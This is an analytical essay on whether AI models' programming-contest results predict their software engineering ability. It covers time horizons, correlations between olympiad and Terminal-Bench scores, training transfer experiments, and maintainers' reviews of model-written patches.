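AI systems can attempt problems from past contests any number of times. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports a program for AHC039, a 2024 contest, that scored higher than the human winner's. ALE-Agent's best program for the same problem would have placed fifth. Newer models may have been trained on the winning solutions, although Imajuku and colleagues found little sign of this in the 2025 models.

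### One long task or many short ones

A system can get a high score in a ten-hour contest without doing ten hours of connected work. If the scorer grades programs quickly, the system can write a complete program, measure it and try again, and each cycle may be a short task. If one attempt in 200 gives an excellent program, 1,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include one, and the scores will show which it is. A contest that a model can win with independent attempts would not count as a ten-hour task by METR's definition.

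The number of attempts matters. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program at most a dozen times in four hours, while ALE-Agent generates hundreds or thousands of candidates. Adding the parallel search raised ALE-Agent's average by 837 points on short contests and 395 on long ones, and increased the cost about ninefold. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares elaborate search systems with two simple methods. One samples many independent programs from a model and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. In all four domains tested, including heuristic optimisation problems, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat a purpose-built system. This is good evidence that much of the benefit comes from sampling and measuring, at least with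 the models and budgets tested.

The reply is that the contestant still has to choose an approach, notice when it has stopped improving, and replace it, which takes a long time even if each test takes seconds. Small adjustments won't turn a poor design into a good one. On AHC016, for example, EvoX abandoned a standard way of comparing graphs for a new one that tolerates noise. The 2026 lighting problem similarly depended on the overall layout, and the system won by far more than it could plausibly have gained by tuning.

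Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem for AHC058, had expected it to require insights that language models struggle to gain from experiments. ALE-Agent won the contest, but he didn't find such insight in its logs, and he thought people still did better on the part of the problem that needed it. He attributed the win to a vast number of trials combined with the model's reasoning. However, the trials led to a form of simulated annealing that he hadn't anticipated, and Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, said the solution went beyond what Nochide had expected.

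An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the same model the same computing budget twice, once to write thousands of independent programs and once for a long run in which it keeps notes and builds on earlier results. If the long run did no better, even on two-week contests, the score would reflect a short horizon and many attempts. OpenAI's results can't settle the question because the number of programs its system tried and the computing power it used are not public.

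The organisers of ISUCON, a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to speed up a web service, faced the same problem in 2026. They placed no restrictions on AI. whywaita (2026) writes in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* that many people had used coding agents on past problems and beaten the old winning scores in a fairly short time. The score-to-time conversion would treat this as an eight-hour task for a winning team, but the old problems are public and the agents have probably learned from them. The organisers therefore put much of the new contest's difficulty outside the source code. Teams had to place data on servers in different regions, with a delay of 100 milliseconds between them, and find abusive users in the server logs. The 662 teams that completed at least one test ran 37,568 in total, or about one every eight or nine minutes per team. People and agents worked together, so the results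 don't give a horizon for the agents alone.

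## Whether models that win contests also do engineering work well

Even if contest results can't be reliably converted into hours, they would be a useful guide to engineering ability if both kinds of task measured the same ability. Models would then be expected to rank in about the same order on both. A model that improves on its predecessor in contests would also be expected to improve in engineering, beyond the progress all models make over time.

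This last condition matters because almost every benchmark score rises from year to year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank the same models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are reversed. The median for pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, but Epoch AI warns that the range of release dates inflates such figures. Its data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models released that far apart will rank similarly on almost any test.

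An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that contest and engineering scores are unrelated among models released in the same month, but both rise by 10 points a year. Individual models scatter around each trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. For models spread evenly over three years, the trend contributes a variance of 30²/12 = 75 and the scatter contributes 9, so the correlation between the two scores is 75/84, or 0.89. For models from a single three-month period, the correlation is 0.05.

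### Two models from 2025

On LiveCodeBench Pro, Zheng and colleagues rated OpenAI's o4-mini-high 1,124 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet with maximum reasoning. o4-mini-high would have been in the top 1.5% of human contestants, and Claude in the lower half. o4-mini-high's odds of solving an easy problem were 8.5 times Claude's (83.1% against 36.6% solved), and its odds of solving a medium one were 81 times Claude's (53.5% against 1.4%). The second ratio is very rough because Claude probably solved only one medium problem. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/71, which suggests that each difficulty level has 71 problems.

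The gap between o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much smaller in engineering. METR added o4-mini to its time horizon estimates in April 2025 together with o3, the larger of the two models. In the January 2026 table, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes, twice Claude's 60 minutes. If o4-mini did no better than o3, its horizon was at most about twice Claude's. With METR's average slope of 0.6, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a task of a given length by 1.8.

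Differences between the tests could explain part of this. Zheng and colleagues gave each model one attempt and no tools, whereas METR's scaffold lets a model run its code and correct it. A model that makes many mistakes but recovers well from them would do badly on Zheng and colleagues' test and well on METR's. o4-mini also came out after Zheng and colleagues assembled their benchmark, so its training data may have included some of the problems. Too little thinking by Claude is a less likely explanation, because it wrote an average of 19,075 tokens (fragments of words) per problem, not far below o4-mini-high's 23,819.

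Among dozens of models, some pair will always show a striking contrast, so a fair test has to include every model with both a contest score and an engineering score.

### Twenty-one models from the summer of 2026

METR's time horizons cover too few of the models in Vals AI's olympiad table for a useful comparison. The table of 29 October 2026 lists 46 models. METR's update log, whose last entry is from May 2026, includes only two of them, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

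Many more models have both a Terminal-Bench score and an olympiad score. In Terminal-Bench, a model works in a command-line environment on tasks such as writing and debugging code or configuring systems, and automatic tests check the result. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives results for 23 models on 66 tasks, and 21 of these models also have an olympiad score from Vals AI. The tasks also cover science, hardware and media, so the scores measure agentic work in general rather than software engineering alone.

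| IOI rank | Model | Release in 2026 | IOI score | Terminal-Bench 4.0 score | Terminal-Bench rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 100.00% | 58.2% | 3= |
| 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 96.89% | 58.2% | 3= |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 95.06% | 64.8% | 1 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 91.17% | 37.3% | 10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 90.78% | 57.9% | 5 |
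| 6 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 26 June | 87.61% | 21.5% | 13 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 84.33% | 53.9% | 6 |
| 8 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.06% | 61.8% | 2 |
| 9 | GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | 82.61% | 49.4% | 7 |
| 10 | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 September | 68.89% | 27.0% | 12 |
| 11 | GLM 5.3 | 14 August | 68.44% | 41.8% | 8 |
| 12 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 67.83% | 11.2% | 21 |
| 13 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 June | 61.78% | 17.3% | 16 |
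| 14 | Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 57.72% | 37.6% | 9 |
| 15 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 56.94% | 19.1% | 15 |
| 16 | GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | 55.56% | 16.4% | 17 |
| 17 | GLM 5.3 Flash | 26 August | 52.50% | 35.8% | 11 |
| 18 | Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 47.61% | 20.3% | 14 |
| 19 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 45.00% | 12.4% | 19= |
| 20 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | 43.94% | 14.5% | 18 |
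| 21 | Grok 4.5 | 16 July | 40.56% | 12.4% | 19= |

The correlations in the next table are not published figures but come from a calculation on these scores.

| Models | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 0.79 |
| All, adjusted for release date | 21 | 0.80 |
| Released in September | 11 | 0.89 |
| Released from June to August | 10 | 0.62 |
| Above 80% on the IOI problems | 9 | 0.34 |
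| Below 70% on the IOI problems | 12 | 0.45 |

Treating the models as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for the overall correlation. Several models come from the same developer, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The adjustment for release date uses the partial correlation:

r = (r_CE − r_CT × r_ET) / √((1 − r_CT²)(1 − r_ET²))

Contest and engineering scores have a rank correlation of 0.79 across the 21 models. Release date has a rank correlation of only 0.26 with contest scores and 0.53 with engineering scores. Controlling for it gives a correlation between the two scores of (0.79 − 0.26 × 0.53) / 0.82, or about 0.80. All the models came out within about three months of each other, so general progress over time had little chance to make the two scores rise together. Restricting the comparison to September alone doesn't weaken the correlation either.

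The correlation is weaker among models of similar strength. No model scores between 70% and 82% on the olympiad problems, and much of the overall agreement comes from the difference between the models above and below that gap. Within each group, a model's rank on one benchmark poorly predicts its rank on the other. Some of this drop occurs because narrowing the range of scores lowers any correlation, and a sample of nine models could easily show a correlation of 0.34 even if the true correlation were zero.

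Model size is one likely reason for the difference between the groups. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on the same day, and they finish in that order on both benchmarks. GPT-6 Sol also beats GPT-6 Luna on both, and GLM 5.3 beats GLM 5.3 Flash. The smaller, cheaper versions would do worse on both benchmarks even if contest and engineering ability had little in common except that both improve with model size.

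### Gains from one version to the next

Comparing each model with its predecessor removes most differences between developers, including differences in scaffold, because Snorkel AI used the same scaffold for both versions. The table above contains eight such pairs.

| Step | Change in IOI score | Change in Terminal-Bench 4.0 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | +38.1 points | +49.4 points |
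| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | +14.3 | +8.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 | +10.7 | +10.9 |
| Grok 4.6 to 4.7 | +10.1 | +17.3 |
| Grok 4.5 to 4.6 | +7.1 | +7.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | −6.2 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | −8.6 | +12.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | −10.9 | +7.9 |

The two scores moved in the same direction in six of the eight steps. The rank correlation of the changes is 0.54, but with only eight steps, unrelated changes would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in six. Without the two Claude Sonnet models, the correlation falls to 0.31.

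Claude Sonnet's large improvement may come mostly from deliberating less before writing code. Vals AI reports that Claude Sonnet 5 used up its output limit of 128,000 tokens on 13 of the 18 olympiad problems before writing any code. Its successor used less than half as many tokens per problem. A change like this could raise a model's scores on both benchmarks without making it better at algorithms or engineering.

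The declines are also uncertain. GPT-6 Sol scored 8.6 percentage points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the olympiad problems, or about one and a half problems out of 18. In NVIDIA's five runs of one system on the six problems from 2026, the scores varied by 8.5 percentage points. Averaging over 18 problems should reduce this variation, but a single run of each model can't establish that GPT-6 Sol is worse at contests.

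### Where the rankings disagree

GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5.5 on the olympiad problems, but the lead is small, since Opus 5.5 misses about 89 of 1,800 points, less than the value of one problem. Opus 5.5 leads Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 6.6 percentage points, or about four tasks. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap, since Snorkel AI gives margins for run-to-run variation of 3.1 points for Opus 5.5 and 2.8 for Astra.

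Whether Opus 5.5 or Astra scores higher depends on the engineering benchmark. Snorkel AI lists results for Senior SWE-bench, a set of senior-level software engineering tasks, on which Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 39.3% to 36.8%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific workflows, Astra leads by 68.1% to 63.3%. Since the order can change between two benchmarks of agentic work, the opposite order on olympiad problems is weak evidence for a separate contest ability.

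A larger disagreement involves GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which have similar olympiad scores of 87.61%, 84.33% and 83.06%. Their order reverses on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where they score 21.5%, 53.9% and 61.8%. If METR's slope of 0.6 also held for Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5.5's time horizon would be three doublings longer than Terra's, or eight times as long. A conversion based on olympiad scores would give Terra a slightly longer horizon than Sonnet 5.5.

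The scaffolds may account for part of this gap. Vals AI ran every model on the olympiad problems in the same scaffold, OpenCode, while Snorkel AI ran Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT models in OpenAI's Codex. On an older version of the benchmark, reported in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 76.40% in a scaffold called Terminus 2 but 57.30% in Codex. When Vals AI used Terminus 2 for both models, Sonnet 5.5 still led Terra, 83.15% to 77.53%, but the difference in log-odds was 0.4, compared with 1.8 in Snorkel AI's results.

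The older tasks may also have made the difference look smaller. According to Terminal-Bench's announcement of version 3.0, many earlier tasks had become too easy, which squeezed scores into a narrow range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on version 3.0. The smaller gap between Terra and Sonnet 5.5 could therefore come from the shared scaffold, the easier tasks, or both.

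Another check uses the 36 models that have both an olympiad score and a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from a common scaffold. The rank correlation, again calculated from the published scores, is 0.61. It rises to 0.71 without Gemini 4 Argon, which ties for first place on the olympiad problems but ranks 31st of the 36 on Terminal-Bench, with 57.68%.

Argon is not necessarily bad at engineering. Snorkel AI reports scores of 16.3% for Argon and 16.6% for Opus 5.5 on SWE-bench CLI, which tests changes across several files in open-source projects. On Terminal-Bench, Argon may have run out of time on many tasks. Vals AI limits the time for each task, and Argon took an average of 14 minutes, more than twice as long as Opus 5.5.

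Newer results show a similar mix of agreement and disagreement. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, a separate run of the same 66 tasks, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first in late November 2026, with 67.2%. The model also did well on the olympiad problems, but its score of 81.89% put it 11th in October.

### Studies of many benchmarks at once

Researchers have also looked for common abilities in larger collections of scores, mostly using factor analysis or principal component analysis (PCA) to find a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences between models. Both methods have long been used on human intelligence tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the idea to AI by treating benchmarks as the tests and model releases as the people taking them. He points out that general intelligence in psychology refers to correlations between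 abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A model's being able to do both contests and engineering is therefore not evidence that a single ability underlies them.

Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in the scores of 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, and each factor rose with model size. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac (2024) instead found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

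A larger analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), found only one factor in Artificial Analysis scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark was strongly related to it (loadings above 0.76).

The number of factors depends heavily on which tests and models go into the analysis. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the results conflict partly because the benchmarks don't cover a wide enough range of abilities, and psychologists took decades to achieve that range in human tests. Ten benchmarks that test similar skills will tend to produce one factor, whatever other abilities the models have.

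Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* comes closest to comparing contests with engineering. It applies PCA to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. The index uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty. A single scale cannot represent a second ability, so Epoch AI needed PCA to look for one.

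Epoch AI limited the analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every listed benchmark had a positive weight on it. The weight was 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, which uses software issues from real projects, and 0.28 for a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest. Models that score higher on this component therefore tend to do better at both software engineering and contest mathematics.

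The second component had positive weights for agentic benchmarks and negative weights for tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The Agent Company, which simulates office work, had the largest positive weight, 0.42, and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had a weight of −0.26. Epoch AI nicknamed this component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all from Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among those five, and o4-mini, which had performed very differently from it on LiveCodeBench Pro, was among the five with the lowest values.

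That match is suggestive, but none of the benchmarks with a large weight on the second component is a programming contest. The component also barely exceeded what Epoch AI found in random data of the same shape. It supports a distinction between agentic work and some kinds of reasoning, but only indirectly supports a distinction between engineering and programming contests.

### Why the scores rise together

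Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant first component. In the "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and improving it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on each one to meet customer demand. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

If one underlying ability drives performance in both contests and engineering, a jump in contest results predicts a longer engineering time horizon, even for a model that nobody has tested on engineering tasks. If developers have to train for each separately, the prediction only works as long as they keep investing in both, and it would fail for a system specialised in contests.

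Epoch AI sees the second component as modest evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. By October 2026, the contrast between its models' engineering and contest programming results had narrowed. Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 all scored above 80% on the olympiad problems and above 50% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic's focus on agentic coding may have improved its models' contest performance, or the company may have trained them on contest problems too.

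Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers haven't trained for and checking whether the results follow the general dimension. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what is in the training data. A developer could run a more direct test by training one copy of a model only on contest problems and another only on engineering tasks, with the same computing budget, and testing both copies on both kinds of work. If the contest copy improved at engineering almost as much as the engineering copy did, a contest result would be good evidence about engineering ability.

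## What contest problems demand and what engineering tasks add

An NVIDIA experiment comes close to training one copy of a model on contests and another on engineering. Wang, Lee and colleagues (*Nemotron-Cascade*, 2025) trained three small models in stages, with a different kind of task in each stage, and measured contest and engineering performance after every stage. In the contest stage, a model attempted 9,800 competition problems and was rewarded only for programs that passed every test. In the repair stage, which came next, it fixed bugs in real repositories, and the reward was larger the closer its fix was to the human one. The table gives the range of changes across the three models for four of the stages.

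| Training stage, in order | Change in LiveCodeBench score | Change in SWE-bench Verified score |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences between answers | +9.2 to +10.6 points | +2.1 to +4.3 points |
| Mathematics problems | −0.3 to +2.2 | +0.1 to +2.3 |
| Contest problems | +2.4 to +4.1 | −0.1 to +1.0 |
| Repository repairs | −0.4 to +0.4 | +3.5 to +5.6 |

Contest training raised the engineering score by an average of 0.6 points, about an eighth of the gain from repair training. Wang and colleagues attribute changes this small to ordinary variation between evaluations. Repair training did not improve contest scores. But training on human preferences raised both scores, partly because it made the models less verbose. Contest and engineering scores can therefore rise together even if training on one barely improves the other.

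The experiment has limits. Contest training raised the contest scores themselves by only about three points, so there was little improvement to transfer. The models also followed a fixed procedure of finding the relevant files, writing a repair and checking it, rather than choosing their own steps, and the repair stage trained only the writing. Writing a repair is arguably the part of engineering most like a contest, which makes the weak transfer more striking.

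Training on long tasks that use tools seems to transfer better. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that one pass over 1,700 agentic coding tasks improved a model's results on six outside benchmarks, including one with multi-hour tasks unlike any in the training set. The same group had earlier trained a model on office work that used several tools but involved no software engineering, and the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of repository tasks, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The models and the amount of training differ from NVIDIA's, so this is only a hint that engineering depends more on managing many steps than on solving algorithmic puzzles.

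Training on contest problems can produce large gains in contests. Ficek and colleagues started with a small model that scored 130 of 600 points at IOI 2025 with one program per problem. They had a stronger model write 1.2 million worked solutions and trained the small one to imitate them, which raised its score to 280. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own successes and failures, raised it to 291. Repeated submissions with feedback then brought it to 468.

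On the ICPC problems, training raised the same model's success rate with single programs from 16.9% to 51%, and its contest horizon from 34 minutes to the 77 minutes estimated earlier. Ficek and colleagues tested the model only on contests and caution that their findings may not generalise further, so this increase is not evidence of a longer engineering horizon. A gold-medal score also no longer requires a large model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model with three billion parameters active at a time that solved ten of the 12 ICPC problems, as many as Google's Gemini system.

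### A contest problem and an eight-hour engineering task

The tasks suggest why so little carries over. In Colouring Game, a Codeforces problem, Alice and Bob take turns on a row of up to 500,000 red and blue cells. Alice picks two neighbouring cells, at least one of them red, and repaints both white. Bob does the same, but needs at least one blue cell. Whoever can't move loses, and the program has one second to work out who wins if both play optimally.

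Zheng and colleagues explain the solution. The player whose colour has more cells wins. If the numbers are equal, only the lengths of the stretches with alternating colours matter. Game theory assigns each length a value, computed from the values of shorter stretches, and these values decide the game. Computing the values directly for lengths up to 500,000 would take around 100 billion steps. But a contestant who prints the first few hundred can notice that they eventually repeat every 34 lengths, and a program that uses this pattern fits into twenty lines.

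The eight-hour METR task from the first section, in which a person speeds up a program that tests trading strategies, is very different.

| | Colouring Game | Speeding up the trading program |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Complete, in a few sentences | A target speed, plus everything the program already does |
| Existing code | None | A working program that the solver has to understand first |
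| Dependent steps | A few deductions, one observation, a short program | Find the slow parts, rewrite them for a graphics processor, check the results, measure, repeat |
| Feedback | Samples, the contestant's own tests and the judge's verdict, none of which reveals the missing idea | Each run shows whether the results still match and how much time the change saved |
| Judging | Right or wrong on hidden tests | Automatic, with a pass mark for the speed-up |

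In other ways, METR's tasks are more like contest problems than ordinary engineering. In its note on the measure's limits, METR describes them as well defined and self-contained, requiring no prior knowledge of a codebase. None involves talking to a person, although most months-long projects require collaboration. AI developers can also train models on any automatically graded task, so models get a lot of practice at this kind of work.

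METR calls tasks "messy" when they have features such as a changing environment or mistakes that can't be undone. In the original time horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such features, hardly any of which are found in contest problems. Models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

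### Which mistakes models made in 2025

Zheng and colleagues had olympiad medallists label the 584 problems of LiveCodeBench Pro by what makes them hard. Knowledge-heavy problems are much easier for someone who knows the right technique or has the code ready. Logic-heavy problems require a careful derivation. Observation-heavy problems, such as Colouring Game, depend on an insight that makes the rest of the solution short.

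The models did well on the first two kinds and badly on the third. Most had ratings below 1500 on game theory and other observation-heavy topics. Longer reasoning helped little on these topics, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse at game theory with reasoning than without. In combinatorics, by contrast, DeepSeek's reasoning model was rated almost 1,400 points higher than its ordinary model.

The medallists also reviewed line by line 125 failed submissions from OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 from people with similar ratings. o3-mini made 34 more errors in the algorithm's logic than the people did, and 25 fewer in the implementation's logic. Every mistake in initialising variables or formatting input and output came from a person. o3-mini also submitted 45 more programs that failed even the sample in the problem statement, but unlike people, it couldn't run the sample before submitting.

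These counts show that o3-mini failed mostly on ideas and was good at implementation, but not that its ideas were worse than those of people with the same rating. Both samples contain only failures and are the same size, so if a model makes few coding mistakes, mistaken ideas will account for a larger share of its failures.

The study also found that no model could solve the hardest problems, but this no longer holds, given GPT-5.2's results on such problems and GPT-6 Astra's perfect olympiad score. Ficek and colleagues found that GLM 5.2 scored 83.8% across all difficulty levels of LiveCodeBench Pro with one program per problem. Models can evidently now find many of the ideas they missed in 2025. It is unclear whether wrong or missing ideas still cause most of the remaining failures, because the detailed error counts cover only o3-mini.

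### A constant chance of failure

Why should longer tasks be harder at all, if each step is easy? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right with a probability of 93.3%. It needs all ten, so it succeeds with probability 0.933¹⁰, or 50%. A task with 20 such steps has a success rate of 25%. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon of h, the model's success rate is:

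p = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon then works like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which is fairly close to the ratio of about a quarter that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A 99% success rate would require tasks only about a seventieth as long as the 50% horizon. Nobody can check this with METR's tasks, because METR estimates that doing so would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

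Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's data for six AI models about as well as METR's own curve, with one fitted number instead of two, though he didn't run a formal statistical comparison. People's success rate fell more slowly than his curve predicts as tasks got longer. They completed about half the tasks at an hour and a half, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%. People may be better than AI models at noticing and correcting their mistakes. The data also combine people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

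When a contest problem depends on one insight, a model needs only one of its ideas to be right. Suppose it can try ten independent ideas, each with a 6.7% chance of being right, and can recognise the right one. It then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.933¹⁰, which is again 50%. Doubling the number of ideas to 20 raises its chance to 75%, whereas doubling the number of required steps in the first example halves the success rate.

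Zheng and colleagues found some evidence that models can solve some contest problems by guessing. With ten attempts per problem instead of one, the rating of o4-mini at medium reasoning effort rose from 1793 to 2334. Three of the five topics with the largest gains were observation-heavy, and a lucky guess can be enough to solve problems of this kind.

In some other contest problems, each step depends on the one before, as in Ord's model. In Group Projects, a logic-heavy example from the same study, the contestant counts the ways to divide up to 200 numbers into groups so that the differences between each group's largest and smallest number add up to at most a given limit. The contestant has to sort the numbers, work out what to keep track of as each one joins a group, and then rewrite the differences so that the running total never exceeds the limit.

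His model can also be compared with the slopes estimated earlier for engineering tasks and LiveCodeBench problems. The table gives success rates on tasks of different lengths for models with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length | Engineering, slope 0.6 | Constant failure rate | Contests, slope 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 77% | 84% | 94% |
| Half the horizon | 65% | 71% | 80% |
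| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 35% | 25% | 20% |
| Four times the horizon | 23% | 6% | 6% |

The engineering curve is flatter than Ord's. He points out that this can happen when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Such differences can't explain the contest curve. If a model solves 94% of problems at a quarter of its horizon and its failure rate per minute stays constant, it should solve at least 79% of problems four times as long (0.943⁴), not 50%. If the rough human times behind the slope of 1.4 are about right, hard contest problems must therefore carry a higher risk of failure per minute as well as take longer.

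If contest problems and engineering tasks shared a time-horizon scale, the minutes would measure different things. For problems like Colouring Game, a one-hour contest horizon means that a model finds the necessary idea in about half of the problems that would take a person an hour. It is weak evidence of whether the model can work through an hour of steps that depend on one another without making a fatal mistake.

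### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

Contests and METR's suite are both scored automatically, whereas engineering work usually has to satisfy the people who maintain the code. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared the two standards on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. One issue was a request for a function that cuts text without splitting multi-character emoji. It specified the function's arguments and linked to related code in the library. The maintainers' solution came with 26 tests.

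The 18 issues took maintainers 20 minutes to four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. With a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, its expected success rate on a 1.3-hour task is 44%, so the result is roughly in line with METR's suite.

METR then reviewed 15 of the runs by hand and found none that maintainers could have merged as it stood. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them also had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of these four, a third of the average time needed to complete an issue from scratch.

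The reviewers in that study worked for METR. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR instead asked four active maintainers to judge 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. To see how strict they were, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the model patches that passed the automatic tests, and that the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic tests.

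If the same proportion held in METR's time horizon suite, a model would produce acceptable code on only a quarter of the tasks at its 50% horizon. The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but that estimate is weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

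Of the five models, GPT-5 is the most interesting to compare with contest results because it solved 11 of the 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC finals. It passed the automatic tests on 61 of the 95 issues, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 63, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. Contest results don't show this weakness because judges don't check whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions.

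Poor code quality may be easy to fix. METR points out that the models had one attempt and no reviewer feedback, while human developers usually revise their work. It adds that better instructions could solve many of the problems. The results show that test scores overstated how useful the code was, but they don't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

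Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write a repository's tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other solutions that work just as well. The issue's description doesn't always match the tests, since maintainers and contributors often settle the details in discussion. In a contest, the problem statement defines what counts as correct, and the judge should accept any program that meets it.

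### What the two kinds of work have in common

Contests still test a skill that engineers need, writing code that works on inputs the programmer hasn't seen. In *Navigating competitive programming in the era of LLMs*, former ICPC finalist arvindr9 credits contests with teaching people to find edge cases and debug quickly, although he thinks contests are moving away from real-world programming.

METR's reviews support the view that this ability is necessary. In the 2025 study, all 11 reviewed runs that failed the tests also lacked working core functionality. In the 2026 study, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. Code that fails its tests is rarely acceptable, even when well documented. This shared requirement may also contribute to the strong correlation between olympiad and Terminal-Bench scores.

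Engineering seems to require only modest contest ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a lower rating on LiveCodeBench Pro than most human contestants, but it had a one-hour time horizon on METR's engineering tasks and passed the maintainers' tests on more than a third of its attempts at real issues. The model had no tools in the contest test, which explains part of the contrast, but tools would be unlikely to raise its rating to grandmaster level. The human patches in METR's 2026 study changed an average of about 17 lines, and few repairs of that size depend on an idea that more than 99.9% of contestants would miss. A model could therefore get much better at the hardest contest problems without getting better at most repository work.

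## Why the fitted doubling times look similar

In NVIDIA's experiment, training on contest problems barely improved performance on repairing code in repositories. Yet METR's cross-domain study found that time horizons on LiveCodeBench and on its own engineering tasks were growing at similar rates. The same progress may drive both trends. But the choice of benchmarks, the measurement period or the assumed human times could have produced similar rates even if the trends have no common cause.

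### How close the agreement is

METR gives doubling times of two to six months for its software and reasoning benchmarks, and about four months for its engineering tasks. The two-to-six-month range is wide, covering fourfold to 64-fold growth a year.

The engineering rate is also uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) refitted METR's data with a model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and found a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1 months). Moss considers this interval too narrow because the model treats the human completion times as exact. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found a doubling time of about six months using a broader collection of benchmarks.

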